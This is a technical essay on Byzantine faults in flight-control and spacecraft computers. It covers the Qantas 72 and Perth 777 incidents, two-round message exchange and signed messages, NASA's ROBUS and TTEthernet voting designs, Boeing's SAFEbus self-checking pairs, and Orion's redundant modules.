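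The ATSB's official report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), traces the incident to a unit that measured the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. One of them failed in June 2001 and began giving falsely high readings. The unit's software excluded it, as intended, but an error in the software could cancel the exclusion after the power was switched off and on. When another accelerometer failed four years later, the software started using the first one again, and the unit sent false acceleration values to the flight computers and the autopilot.

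This sequence can be explained without two receivers having read the same data differently. The captain tried the left autopilot and then the right one, and the aircraft behaved in much the same way with both, which suggests that they were getting the same bad data. The ATSB found that the unit's flight control outputs were wrong while its navigation outputs, such as ground speed, were not. These were different quantities, calculated for different purposes, so this difference doesn't make the fault Byzantine. If it did, almost any fault in a unit with several outputs would count.

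The flight computers compared the accelerations with those from a separate backup unit, which reduced the initial pitching. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that earlier analysis and testing had indicated that this check was unnecessary. Boeing advised airlines on 9 August 2005 not to fly a 777 whose backup unit was out of service, according to *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*.

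Johnson and Holloway instead attribute the danger in this incident to an accumulation of hidden faults, which agreement among the receivers would not have removed. The unit tolerated its first failure so well that it stayed in service for four years with a bad accelerometer. Its redundancy hid the damage from the crew, and the airline did not have to replace the unit in response to its maintenance messages.

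### Qantas flight 72

Qantas 72 is harder to classify, because the event that injured people and the computer faults that followed had different causes. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending spikes in its data. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

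The important spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Each of the three air data units supplied a value, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If either of the first two differed greatly from the other values, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next values without checking them for a deviation, so a second spike present at that moment entered the calculation.

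In Airbus's simulation of the first dive, the faulty unit gave an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees and the second unit gave 2.3, so the average was about 26. The computers lowered the nose as if the aircraft were about to stall. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that the faulty unit had sent altitude data labelled as angle of attack.

The dive would have happened even if every computer had agreed that the first unit read 50.6 degrees and the second 2.3, because they would still have calculated an average of 26 and lowered the nose. The middle of the three units' values would have been about 2.3, since the second and third units were working normally. The captain's instruments fluctuated and the first officer's did not because the two sets drew on different air data units, so the difference does not indicate a Byzantine fault.

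The command and monitor channels within each flight control computer did disagree. They sampled the angle of attack at different moments, so the second spike entered their calculations at slightly different times, and they briefly calculated different elevator positions. The same mechanism later played a part in the Taipei landing.

During the first dive, computer 1 detected such a difference and could no longer control the elevators. Computer 3 took over as master, and computer 2 began to move the elevators. Seconds later, computer 3 also detected a difference between its channels and shut down, leaving computer 2 in charge. The crew followed the instructions on their display and restarted computer 3. In the second dive, less than three minutes after the first, computer 2 lost control of the elevators and computer 3 shut down again. Computer 1 became master again, but under a control law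 with fewer automatic protections.

By the standard applied to the Taipei landing, this was a Byzantine failure, because two observers of the same signal got different values, and computers that relied on agreement between their channels lost functions as a result. But the failure resulted from the false data and did not cause the first dive. It may have made the second dive milder, because one of the two protections that had lowered the nose the first time was not available under the reduced control law. In Airbus's simulation, the change of law limited the elevator movement to 6 degrees, compared with 10 in the first dive.

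Driscoll mentioned an earlier, unrecognised Byzantine failure on the A330. He may have meant the incident in the ATSB's report, but this is a guess. The report describes a disagreement between the channels and treats the resulting faults as consistent with the system's designed logic.

The flight also shows how much operating experience it can take to reveal a design error. The ATSB knew of no other time this weakness had led to a dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the system before it entered service but did not find the problem.

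### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 passengers went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and the recall focused on the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons. HackerNoon's *rays cosmic vs. code* puts the number of aircraft affected at 6,000. At the end of November, European and American regulators issued emergency directives requiring airlines to install a software fix or replace hardware before the aircraft flew again.

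Corrupted data can cause a Byzantine fault, as the heavy-ion tests on the TTP/C chip showed, but it can also cause a symmetric fault. If a flipped bit changes a stored elevator command from 2 degrees to 10 and the computer sends 10 to every receiver, they all agree on the wrong value.

The public explanation of the recall covers the data corruption but not how the error spread. The remedy also does not show whether the fault was Byzantine, because better software or different hardware could fix Byzantine and non-Byzantine faults alike. To count the incident as Byzantine, investigators would have to show that at least two receivers got different data from the same source in the same cycle.

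## Exchanging copies of messages and voting on them

The Shuttle's four computers could have stayed in agreement if they had compared what they received before acting on it. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994) reported that the Shuttle did this for some inputs that its designers considered critical, although in theory all inputs need it. A full exchange among four nodes, with two rounds of messages, is enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault anywhere in the group.

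### Two rounds among four nodes

Suppose node A holds a value that nodes B, C and D need. In the first round, A sends it to all three. In the second, each of the three relays the value it received to the other two. Each then holds three copies, one directly from A and two relayed, and takes the majority. If there is no majority, it uses a default value that the designers set in advance.

First let A be faulty, so that it sends 5 to B and C but 7 to D.

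| Node | Directly from A | Relayed copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 from C, 7 from D | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 from B, 7 from D | 5 |
| D | 7 | 5 from B, 5 from C | 5 |

D gives up the value it received directly. If A had sent 5, 7 and 9, B, C and D would each have held all three numbers, found no majority and used the default. They always agree in this case because they are healthy and relay correctly, so they all vote on the same set of copies.

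Now suppose A is healthy and sends 5 to everyone, but D is faulty and reports 9 to B and 2 to C.

| Node | Directly from A | Relayed copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 from C, 9 from D | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 from B, 2 from D | 5 |

This time B and C hold different sets, but each set contains two copies of the true value. With only three nodes, B would have had one 5 and one 9, with no way to choose between them. Each relay reads the message and transmits it as a new signal, so even a weak signal from A enters the vote as definite bits.

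### Three computers and a relay

On a real vehicle, each computer often has its own sensor, so the computers run one exchange for each reading. *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Loveless, 2016) works through a case with three flight computers and a fourth unit, called an interstage, that only relays messages. The interstage supplies the fourth fault containment zone that the 3*m* + 1 rule requires, without the expense of a fourth full computer. The interstage needs only one path to each sender, whereas a computer that has to agree with the others needs three separate paths.

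Computers 1, 2 and 3 read 56, 59 and 60 from their sensors. Computer 2 is faulty and sends a different number to each of the other units. After the second round, computers 1 and 3 both find that their three copies of computer 2's reading disagree, so they record no value for it. Both hold the list 56, nothing, 60 and apply the same rule to it. If the rule is to take the average, both continue with 58.

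The exchange guarantees only that both computers use the same number, which may be wrong. If the sensor on computer 1 had read 20 instead of 56, both computers would have continued with 40. Protecting against wrong readings requires more sensors and a rule such as taking the middle value.

A sender also has to vote on the copies of its own value that come back to it, and use the result instead of the original. Suppose a computer sends a 5, but a fault in its transmitter changes it to a 9 on two of its three outgoing paths. The other computers vote and adopt 9. If the sender kept using 5, it would disagree with them.

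Loveless lists NASA's X-38, NASA's Ares I and the Delta IV rocket as examples of this layout. Their computers exchange readings over a dedicated link, separate from the buses that connect them to sensors and actuators.

### What the exchange costs

Exchanging one value among four nodes takes at least nine messages, three from A and two from each of the three relays. Loveless counts 15 because he has all four nodes send to the other three in the second round.

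Tolerating *m* faults takes *m* + 1 rounds. With two faulty nodes, a relay can give different reports to different nodes while the original sender is also faulty, so the healthy nodes need a third round to compare the relays' reports. Tolerating two faults also takes seven nodes. The sender transmits to six nodes, each of these relays to five others, and each of those reports goes on to four more, which makes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages for one value. Nodes can pack many values into one transmission, but even then all seven must transmit in each of three rounds. That is 21 transmissions for every one in a system without redundancy, or 21 times the bandwidth if all transmissions are equally long.

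Time is often scarcer than bandwidth, because every round has to last long enough for the slowest permitted message to arrive. Flight control systems usually have time for only two rounds, which limits them to tolerating one Byzantine fault at a time, however many nodes they have.

### Signed messages

Signatures, extra bits that only a message's originator can calculate, reduce the number of nodes needed. B and C exchange the signed messages they received from A. If A is faulty and sent a 1 to B and a 0 to C, both end up with conflicting values signed by A. Only a faulty A could have produced these, so both use the default value. If A is healthy and C is faulty, C cannot forge A's signature on a 0, so B keeps the 1 it received from A.

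With signed messages, three nodes are enough to tolerate one fault, and by Loveless's method of counting they send eight messages instead of 15. The exchange still takes two rounds. According to Loveless, many launch vehicles rely on signatures to avoid needing a fourth node, but he considers signatures too unreliable for long missions.

The signature must be long enough that an altered message is unlikely to pass by chance. Suppose a broken relay makes random changes to 25 messages a second, the rate at which the Shuttle's faulty box sent bad ones. With a 16-bit signature, one in 65,536 altered messages would pass, so of the 90,000 altered each hour, about one would get through. Loveless asks for at least 60 bits, which would reduce the chance of a false message passing in an hour to less than one in ten trillion.

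He also says such signatures require a lot of computation, but this objection is weaker for the simplest schemes. In *CrossTalk*, Loveless, Phan and colleagues (2023) signed and checked a 200-byte message in about 0.01 milliseconds on computers comparable to those in spacecraft.

Driscoll and his colleagues at Honeywell raise a different objection, that nobody can prove a signature is strong enough to meet the required failure rate. The figure for 60 bits assumes random alterations, but faulty hardware may not behave randomly. A relay with a memory fault might resend an old message whose signature is still valid. A few bits stuck at ½ might produce two messages that both pass the check, as in a Schrödinger's CRC. To rely on the signature, a designer would have to show that all such events together occur less than once in a billion hours.

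A single forged message that passes the signature check can break agreement. If A is healthy and sends a signed 1, and C changes it to a validly signed 0, B finds a conflict and uses the default while A continues with the 1. The unsigned exchange among four nodes doesn't require an estimate of how likely a forgery is to pass, because the majority stays the same whatever the faulty relay sends.

### Errors in hand-written proofs

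The unsigned exchange depends on its logic being right, and experts have made mistakes in that logic. Thambidurai and Park's algorithm, which treats severe and mild faults separately, was supposed to tolerate *a* asymmetric, *s* symmetric and *b* benign faults among *n* nodes whenever

*n* > 2*a* + 2*s* + *b* + *m*,

where *m* + 1 is the number of rounds and *m* is at least *a*. With two rounds, five nodes should therefore withstand one asymmetric and one benign fault, since 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Researchers who later checked the algorithm with a theorem-proving program found that it can fail in exactly this case.

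The failure occurs when the sender A is silent and node E is faulty. The healthy nodes B, C and D correctly report that they received nothing, but E tells B that A sent a 5 and tells C that A sent a 7. If the nodes discard all error reports before voting, B is left with only the 5 and C with only the 7. The remedy is to count "A sent nothing" as a value in the vote and to discard only reports that are themselves missing or damaged. The researchers' first repair was also wrong, although they had "proved" it with ordinary mathematics.

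### SPIDER and ROBUS

NASA's Langley Research Center made machine-checked proofs part of the design of SPIDER, a family of fault-tolerant computer systems for aircraft. *A Conceptual Design for a Reliable Optical Bus (ROBUS)*, by Miner, Malekpour and Torres, describes SPIDER's central network. ROBUS handles the exchange of message copies, so the attached computers can be ordinary, and designers can combine them as they like. For example, three computers might run a critical function and vote on the results, while another runs a less important function alone.

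ROBUS contains two kinds of unit. Each bus interface unit connects one computer to the network. The redundancy management units act as relays. Every interface unit has a link to every redundancy unit, but there are no links between two units of the same kind. A message crosses the network in five steps:

1. A computer passes its message to its interface unit in its scheduled time slot.
2. The interface unit sends the message to all redundancy units.
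3. Each redundancy unit sends what it received to all interface units. If it received nothing valid, it sends "source error" instead.
4. Each interface unit ignores any redundancy unit whose message is missing or malformed, and looks for a majority among the rest.
5. It passes the majority value, or "no majority", to its computer.

"Source error" counts as a value in the vote, which avoids the mistake in the earlier algorithm.

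The following table shows a network with three interface units and three redundancy units, in which interface unit 1 sends a value to the other two interface units. In the first row, interface unit 1 is faulty and sends 5, 5 and 7 to the three redundancy units. In the second row, it correctly sends 5 to all three, but the third redundancy unit is faulty. In the last row, both units are faulty. Interface unit 1 sends 5 to the first redundancy unit and 7 to the second, and the third redundancy unit sends 5 to interface unit 2 and 7 to interface unit 3.

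| Faulty | Interface unit 2 receives | Interface unit 3 receives | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface unit 1 | 5, 5, 7 | 5, 5, 7 | 5 and 5 |
| Third redundancy unit | 5, 5, 9 | 5, 5, 2 | 5 and 5 |
| Both | 5, 7, 5 | 5, 7, 7 | 5 and 7 |

The last row breaks one of the three assumptions about faults on which the proof rests:

1. The healthy interface units outnumber those that send wrong data, whether symmetrically or asymmetrically.
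2. The same is true of the redundancy units.
3. Asymmetric faults are present in at most one of the two kinds of unit.

The third assumption leaves only two cases to prove. If no redundancy unit has an asymmetric fault, all healthy interface units receive the same list and reach the same result, even if the sender was inconsistent. If no interface unit has an asymmetric fault, all healthy redundancy units relay the same value, and by the second assumption they form a majority. The proof also requires the units to know the schedule and to keep their clocks from differing by more than a known amount.

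### How likely the assumptions are to hold

Miner and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ for the chance that ROBUS fails during a ten-hour mission. As a rough default, they assume each unit fails once in a million hours. The chance of breaking the first or second assumption falls quickly as designers add units. With five units of a kind, three would have to fail, and the chance of that in ten hours is about 10⁻¹⁴.

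Adding units makes the third assumption less safe, because an asymmetric fault can then start in more places. Suppose every fault is asymmetric and the network never removes a faulty unit. With three units of each kind, the chance that both kinds have a fault within ten hours is (3 × 10⁻⁵)², or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. With five of each kind, it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 25 times the limit. If only one fault in ten is asymmetric, the chance with five of each kind falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is acceptable. The design therefore still depends on the unmeasured share of faults that are Byzantine, though far less than an unprotected system does.

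Removing a faulty unit before a second one fails also helps, but the network may remove a healthy unit by mistake, as happened on the Shuttle and in TTP/C. Miner and colleagues cite a proof that, with Byzantine faults, no method can guarantee that it will find every faulty unit and never mistake a healthy one for faulty. They chose to protect healthy units, which sometimes leaves a faulty one in the network.

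In ROBUS, when a unit can only narrow a problem down to two others, it records a suspicion against both. Once it has enough evidence against one, it makes an accusation. The units then share their accusations through the same exchange that carries ordinary data, so all healthy units of the same kind vote on an identical set.

### What NASA proved

When Miner and colleagues wrote their paper, machine-checked proofs of the exchange and diagnosis protocols were complete. For clock synchronisation, they had checked the main properties but had not yet joined them into one proof. In an overview of SPIDER, NASA Langley lists clock synchronisation among the mechanisms it has proved correct.

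These proofs establish that the protocols work if the assumptions hold, but not how often the assumptions hold. A protocol proof also does not by itself cover the circuits that implement the protocol. *Verification of the FtCayuga fault-tolerant microprocessor system. Volume 1* describes a hardware-level proof for a design in which four microprocessors perform the whole exchange as one special instruction. The proof assumes that the four run in step, which a real system has to achieve by other means.

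### Voting through Ethernet switches

ROBUS needs special interface and redundancy units, but a later NASA design uses commercial network switches as the relays. Ordinary Ethernet is unsuitable for flight control because a message has to wait an unpredictable time whenever another one needs the same switch output. Loveless's *On TTEthernet for Integrated Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Networks* explains that Time-Triggered Ethernet adds synchronised clocks and a fixed schedule for critical messages, while less critical traffic shares the same cables. NASA's Orion spacecraft uses a variant of Time-Triggered Ethernet.

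In 2017, Loveless and colleagues at NASA and the network manufacturer TTTech proposed a voting system for such a network. The system has three flight computers and two or three switches, and every computer connects to every switch. In the first round of the exchange, the sender transmits its message to the switches, and in the second, the switches send it to all the computers. The design therefore needs neither a fourth computer nor a separate link for the exchange.

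In the first example, computer 1 reads a 5 from a device on its own bus and shares it, but a fault makes the computer send a wrong value, K, to one switch. In the second, a motion sensor connected directly to the network sends 5 to one switch, K to another and nothing to the third.

| Sender | Switch 1 relays | Switch 2 relays | Switch 3 relays | Result at every computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | K | 5 | 5 | 5 |
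| Motion sensor | 5 | K | nothing | no majority |

In the second case the computers get no reading from the sensor, but they all know this and can all use another sensor instead. Without the vote, they might have disagreed. *CrossTalk* explains that receivers on such networks normally accept the first valid copy to arrive and discard later ones. Since some switches are busier than others, the 5 could arrive first at one computer and the K at another, even though every switch is healthy.

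Commands to the actuators travel the same way in reverse. Each interface unit near the actuators gets one value from each of the three computers, either by voting on the copies or by accepting the first valid one, and then votes on the three values. The vote on copies ignores any copy missing from a switch, but the vote among computers still counts a missing value toward the total of three. If two computers were silent and the third sent a wrong command, that command would therefore have only one vote out of three and would be rejected.

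The switches also send every command back to the computers, which repeat the vote and can identify which computer disagrees. The network hardware can do all this, so the flight software reads values on which the computers have already agreed.

### Switches that may lose messages but not invent them

The design assumes that a faulty computer or sensor may send anything at any time, including different values to different switches. It assumes that a faulty switch may lose messages or deliver them to only some receivers, but cannot create a valid message or turn one valid message into another.

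This restriction makes it safe to ignore missing copies, because a switch that can only lose messages cannot add a false value to the vote. In the case where Thambidurai and Park's algorithm failed, discarding the error reports let a false value from one faulty relay decide the vote.

Each switch contains two halves that process every message separately, and it transmits only if they agree. For a false message to get out, both halves would have to fail at the same time in a matching way. Loveless and colleagues put the failure rate of each half at 10⁻⁶ per hour and multiply:

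10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹².

That is a thousand times better than the target of 10⁻⁹, but only if the halves fail independently. If one failure in a thousand came from a shared part and affected both halves alike, the rate would be 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, and the switch alone would use up the whole allowance. According to the 2016 slides, the two halves of TTTech's switch shared a power supply and an oscillator, each with a separate monitor to catch its failures. Seven years later, *CrossTalk* described switches of this type as having separate power and clocks for the two halves.

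In the slides, Loveless says designers can either prove that the self-checking catches every fault or install three switches and vote, so that a false message from one switch is outvoted. Two switches are enough only with such a proof. Later security research by NASA and the University of Michigan raised doubts about how well such networks isolate critical traffic from other devices.

There is still a good case for treating switches as more reliable than computers. Self-checking devices are expensive to develop, but many vehicles can use the same switch, whereas each type of sensor would need its own design. Clock synchronisation in these networks also depends on switches failing only by losing messages, so a switch that failed in a worse way could cause problems even if the data votes were designed to withstand it.

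### Reducing the delay

Agreeing on sensor data before every calculation can take half or more of the total time from sensor to actuator. Gujarati's *In-ConcReTeS* (2022), which brings interactive consistency to real-time systems on Ethernet, explains why ready-made data-centre protocols are a bad fit. Their designers aimed for high throughput rather than predictable timing, and the protocols perform poorly on small embedded computers.

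Igor, the protocol that Loveless and colleagues designed for spacecraft and aircraft, uses a method called eager execution. With three redundant sensors, each computer starts three calculations at once on separate processor cores, one for each reading, while the computers are still exchanging messages to agree on a reading. They then keep the result for the agreed reading and discard the others. If the exchange takes 4 milliseconds and the calculation takes 10, the total time falls from 14 milliseconds to 10. However, the computers do at least three times as much work, and tolerating one fault takes four computers instead of three.

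CrossTalk, the later protocol by Loveless and colleagues, moves the agreement into the network to avoid this extra work. Vehicles with switched networks usually have two or three complete copies of the network, called planes. CrossTalk adds a few cables between matching switches in different planes, and each message passes through several of these crossing points on its way to the computers.

With two planes and two crossing points, the network can withstand one faulty switch that loses messages. Suppose a message enters plane 1, and the first switch passes it along that plane but fails to copy it to plane 2. The second switch then makes the copy, and the healthy plane 2 delivers it to every computer. If the faulty switch is in plane 2, plane 1 delivers the message to every computer. A message that reaches one healthy computer therefore reaches all of them, so the computers do not have to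 exchange copies.

This also covers some double faults that the 2017 design was not meant to handle. Suppose a faulty sensor sends its message to only one switch, and that switch is also faulty and delivers it to only one computer. In the 2017 design, that computer would have a value and the others would not.

A single-round exchange is vulnerable to timing faults. If a faulty sensor sends late, its message can reach one computer just before the deadline and another just after it, as happened with TTP/C. In a two-round exchange, the first computer would pass the message on in the second round. Without a second round, it cannot find out whether the others received the message in time. Loveless and colleagues proved that no single-round protocol can guarantee agreement by a fixed deadline if timing faults are possible. A computer that receives the message in time must accept it, because the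 sender may be healthy, and one that has received nothing by the deadline must use the default, because the sender may have failed completely. Moving the deadline does not help, as with TTP/C's receive window.

They get around this result by having the first switch stamp each message with its time of arrival. The computers use the stamp, which is the same in every copy, to decide whether to accept the message, and they wait long enough for any message with an acceptable stamp to reach them all. This works only if switches never write a false stamp, so it requires more trust in them than the 2017 design already did.

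In tests with real avionics network cards and partly simulated switches, CrossTalk's delay was similar to Igor's or shorter. The difference in computing load was larger. In one comparison, Loveless and colleagues generated random sets of tasks that would fully occupy three processor cores, and required the system to tolerate one faulty computer and one faulty switch. CrossTalk could meet all deadlines for 88 per cent of the sets, while a combination of signed messages and Igor could do so for 1 per cent.

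### Formal analysis of a whole flight controller

Proving that a message exchange works correctly does not show that the aircraft flies properly when a sensor fails. In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of sensor failures on flight in an open-source model of an airliner's autopilot. They gave the model three sensors for each measured quantity and a voter for each group of three. If exactly one pair of readings agrees to within a threshold, the voter averages that pair. Otherwise it averages all three.

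They then commanded a climb at 2.5 metres per second. One requirement was that the vertical speed settle within 5 per cent of the target in ten seconds. With single sensors, moderate noise or a slow drift in one reading was enough to violate it. With three sensors, one of them faulty, the model met all four requirements. The method is more systematic than ordinary testing because a program derives the test scenarios from a formal model and guarantees that they cover the chosen combinations of faults. It does not prove that the requirements hold for every possible flight, since they are checked on simulated runs.

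This voter works alone, like the 2025 voter with the machine-checked proof, so the analysis cannot reveal a disagreement between voters. Suppose two flight computers each run a copy with a threshold of 1, and the sensors read 5, about 6, and 9. One copy samples the second sensor at 5.99, finds that it agrees with the first, and outputs about 5.5. The other samples it at 6.01, finds no pair that agrees, and outputs about 6.7. Exchanging readings before the vote would prevent this disagreement.

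## Self-checking pairs and signal filtering

In a full exchange, a faulty node can send anything, and the healthy nodes outvote it afterwards. Designers can also stop the fault earlier with self-checking pairs or signal filters. A self-checking pair goes silent when its two halves disagree, and a filter cleans up a doubtful signal before it branches to several receivers. Honeywell built the Boeing 777's cockpit computers around self-checking pairs, and NASA's Orion spacecraft also uses them.

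### Two units that compare their work

The two halves of a self-checking pair take the same inputs and do the same calculation. Suppose one half calculates a valve setting of 5 and the other, because radiation has flipped a bit, gets 9. Because the results differ, the pair sends neither value, so there is no need to work out which half is wrong. The other nodes all receive nothing in that time slot. Honeywell's MMFCS prototype pioneered such pairs in the late 1970s.

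A clean failure is much easier to tolerate than a Byzantine one. Rushby (2003), in *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, a study for NASA, cites a clock synchronisation algorithm that works with *n* nodes whenever

*n* > 3*a* + 2*s* + *b*,

where *a* is the number of nodes with unrestricted faults, *s* the number with symmetric faults and *b* the number whose faults every receiver detects. Two unrestricted faults require seven nodes, while two detectable ones require only three. If each of those three nodes is a pair, the total is six units instead of seven, so the saving in hardware is small. The larger gain comes when most of the nodes have failed. Two ordinary computers that disagree cannot tell which of them is wrong, but a single remaining pair can still check itself.

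A self-checking pair, like a self-checking network switch, lets a wrong value out only if both halves produce the same error. But the pair goes silent more often than a single unit would. If each half fails once in 100,000 hours, the pair stops about once in 50,000 hours, and each time the system also loses a healthy half.

### How close a pair comes to a fail-stop processor

A fail-stop processor, an ideal in fault-tolerance theory, halts cleanly when it fails and leaves its data readable. *Byzantine Generals in Action* explains that nobody can build one from finite hardware, because enough failures could disable all of its error detection. The paper instead presents a design for a machine that behaves like a fail-stop processor as long as no more than *k* of its components fail. The machine uses *k* + 1 processors to run the program and 2*k* + 1 to store the results.

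For *k* = 1, two processors run the program and three storage processors hold copies of its data. The storage processors accept a new value only if both program processors request it. If the requests differ, the storage processors record that the machine has failed and signal it to halt. Other machines can read that record and recover the stored data from any two matching copies.

A self-checking pair has the equivalent of the two program processors but lacks the three that store data. It halts on a mismatch, and on a network with fixed time slots the other nodes can detect that it has stopped sending. They can't retrieve its data, however, so any node that takes over must already have its own copy.

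Even the five-processor machine needs Byzantine agreement. A faulty program processor could send different requests to different storage processors, so the storage processors have to run an agreement protocol for every write. A self-checking pair has a similar problem at its inputs. If its two halves read an input differently, the pair shuts down even though both halves are healthy, as the A330's computers did at Taipei.

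Some faults also escape the comparison. If the circuit that drives the output wire is weak, both halves may correctly calculate a 1 while the wire carries a ½. A software error can give both halves the same wrong answer. Rushby concludes that designers must either show that the checks catch every fault or build the rest of the system to tolerate at least one that they miss.

### Why Driscoll prefers self-shutdown to a vote-out

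To vote out a faulty unit, the other computers must identify it from the messages they receive. The Shuttle's computers got this wrong, and no method can always get it right. Rushby writes that the system therefore risks either keeping a faulty unit or excluding a healthy one while the faulty one remains.

A self-checking pair avoids this decision because it only has to detect whether its two halves differ. No other node can exclude it, and if it shuts down by mistake, the system loses one node. This supports Driscoll's preference, provided the halves agree on their inputs.

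### SAFEbus step by step

SAFEbus connects the computer modules inside the cabinets of the Boeing 777's Airplane Information Management System (AIMS), which runs the cockpit displays and other functions. The avionics industry standardised it as ARINC 659. *SAFEbus* (Hoyme and Driscoll, 1993) states that the chance of a bus error reaching the software undetected had to be less than one in a billion per hour.

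Each module has two interface units, called x and y here, and there are four buses, named Ax, Ay, Bx and By. A message travels as follows:

1. Each interface unit looks up the current time slot in its own copy of the schedule.
2. If both units find that it is their module's turn, unit x sends the message on Ax and Bx, and unit y sends it on Ay and By. Each unit controls its partner's output circuits, so neither can transmit if the other's schedule forbids it.
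3. In the receiving module, both interface units read all four buses and compare them in four ways.
4. The two units exchange the results of their comparisons and keep only the matches that both of them found.
5. From those matches, both units select the same good bus and store its data.

*Apparatus and method for transmitting information between dual redundant components*, a Honeywell patent by Driscoll and Hoyme, describes the four comparisons. Each compares a bus driven by unit x with one driven by unit y and yields one bit of a four-bit result. The receivers never compare Ax with Bx, because both come from unit x and could carry the same error. The table shows some of the possible results.

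| What is wrong | Ax = Ay | Bx = By | Ax = By | Bx = Ay | Usable buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | any |
| Bx | yes | no | yes | no | Ax |
| Ay and Bx, in different ways | no | no | yes | no | Ax or By |
| Everything from unit x | no | no | no | no | none |

The third row shows the benefit of comparing across the A and B buses. A receiver that compared only Ax with Ay and Bx with By would have lost the message, although two good copies had arrived.

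The last column follows the more lenient of two rules in the patent. The stricter rule, for critical data such as flight control signals, requires at least three matches. One bad bus breaks two comparisons, so the receiver discards the message under that rule. Exactly three matches cannot occur if every bus has a definite value, because three matches would make all four buses equal and the fourth comparison would match too. Exactly three matches therefore indicate either a broken comparison circuit or a signal that different comparison circuits read differently.

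### How the two halves choose the same input

Step 4 protects against Byzantine signals. Suppose a weak circuit leaves one bit on Ax at ½. The first interface unit in the receiving module reads it correctly, and the second misreads it.

| | Ax = Ay | Bx = By | Ax = By | Bx = Ay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit finds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second unit finds | no | yes | no | yes |
| Both find (logical AND) | no | yes | no | yes |

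After the AND, only Bx appears in two matches, so both units use Bx. If the fault is instead in the sender's unit x and weakens both Ax and Bx, the first receiving unit may still find four matches while the second finds none. The exchange then leaves no match, so both receiving units discard the message. Without it, the first would accept the message and the second would reject it, and their later outputs would differ.

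This exchange takes place inside one module. Another module on the same buses may read both weak signals correctly and keep the message, so two modules can still disagree about whether it arrived. But they cannot accept different values if unit x is the only faulty part, because any value they accept must match a bus driven by the healthy unit y. If the modules need to agree, those that have the message can relay it to the others. One copy is enough because a self-checking relay sends either the true value or nothing usable.

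Loveless and colleagues call this approach "hierarchical" and contrast it with the full exchange used in SPIDER. The name fits because the two halves of each pair reach agreement before the pairs agree with one another.

### Other protections and the price

SAFEbus also encodes each message differently on each of its four buses. Ax carries the data unchanged, and Bx carries them inverted. Ay carries them with every second bit inverted, and By carries the inverse of Ay. For example, the bits 1011 are sent as 1011 on Ax, 0100 on Bx, 1110 on Ay and 0001 on By. At every moment two lines are high and two are low. If interference drives all four high, the receiver decodes two as 1 and two as 0, and so detects the disturbance. Two modules that transmit at once also produce illegal combinations as soon as their data differ.

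To synchronise their clocks, all interface units send a pulse at the same time, and each bus combines these pulses into one. Every unit sets its clock by the end of the combined pulse. A faulty unit could hold its pulse too long, but its partner eventually cuts it off, and the delay affects only the two buses that the faulty unit drives.

According to Rushby, SAFEbus can tolerate any number of failed modules at any rate, as long as one good module remains for each function and no more than one half of a pair fails. TTP/C allows for at most one fault every two rounds. In 2003, Rushby put the cost of SAFEbus's duplication at a few hundred dollars per node and called SAFEbus both the most mature and the most expensive of the four designs he compared.

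### Three systems on one Boeing 777

Driscoll describes three levels of protection on the same aircraft. AIMS, with its SAFEbus cabinets, has full coverage of Byzantine faults. The flight controls have only a scheme like signed messages, because their designers found the problem too late to add a full exchange. The inertial system, which measures the aircraft's motion, recovers from Byzantine failures by an unconventional method that nobody had described in the literature as of 2021.

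A two-round exchange among four nodes turns one transmission into four on a shared bus, where every node hears each transmission. Boeing required SAFEbus to have 50 per cent spare capacity for growth, but that would not have been enough to add a full exchange for all the data later, and capacity is hard to add late in a design. SAFEbus instead makes the comparison in the receiving module, over a link between its two halves, so agreement within a pair adds no traffic to the buses.

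The weaker scheme does not necessarily make the flight controls unsafe, but it does make them harder to prove safe. The cockpit displays have stronger protection than the controls that move the wings and tail because the two design teams learned of the problem at different times.

### Orion's flight computers

Orion, the capsule for NASA's crewed Artemis missions, has two vehicle management computers, each with two flight computer modules. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, updated in September 2026, each module is internally redundant and constantly checks that its operations match. If they don't, the module stops all outputs and resets itself. Because a self-checking pair lacks stored data to recover from, the module gets the spacecraft's location and current situation from the other modules before rejoining them. The whole process takes no more than 22 seconds.

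Orion selects commands from its modules by priority, instead of having the modules vote as the Shuttle's computers did. *Orion spacecraft's avionics designed for reliability in deep space* (Cole, 2015) quotes Matthew Lemke, NASA's manager for Orion's avionics, who explains that all four modules send commands independently and the units that operate the thrusters and valves follow a priority table. These units use module 1's command if it is there, otherwise module 2's, and so on. In SAFEbus, a backup module can similarly start transmitting a few bit times into a slot if the main one has stayed silent.

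*Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), a blog post that quotes a magazine article by Logan Kugler, reports that eight processors run the flight software in parallel, two in each module. A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026) quotes the same article's claim that Orion can lose three modules in 22 seconds and continue on the last. That figure is consistent with NASA's recovery time, because the first module may still be recovering when the third fails.

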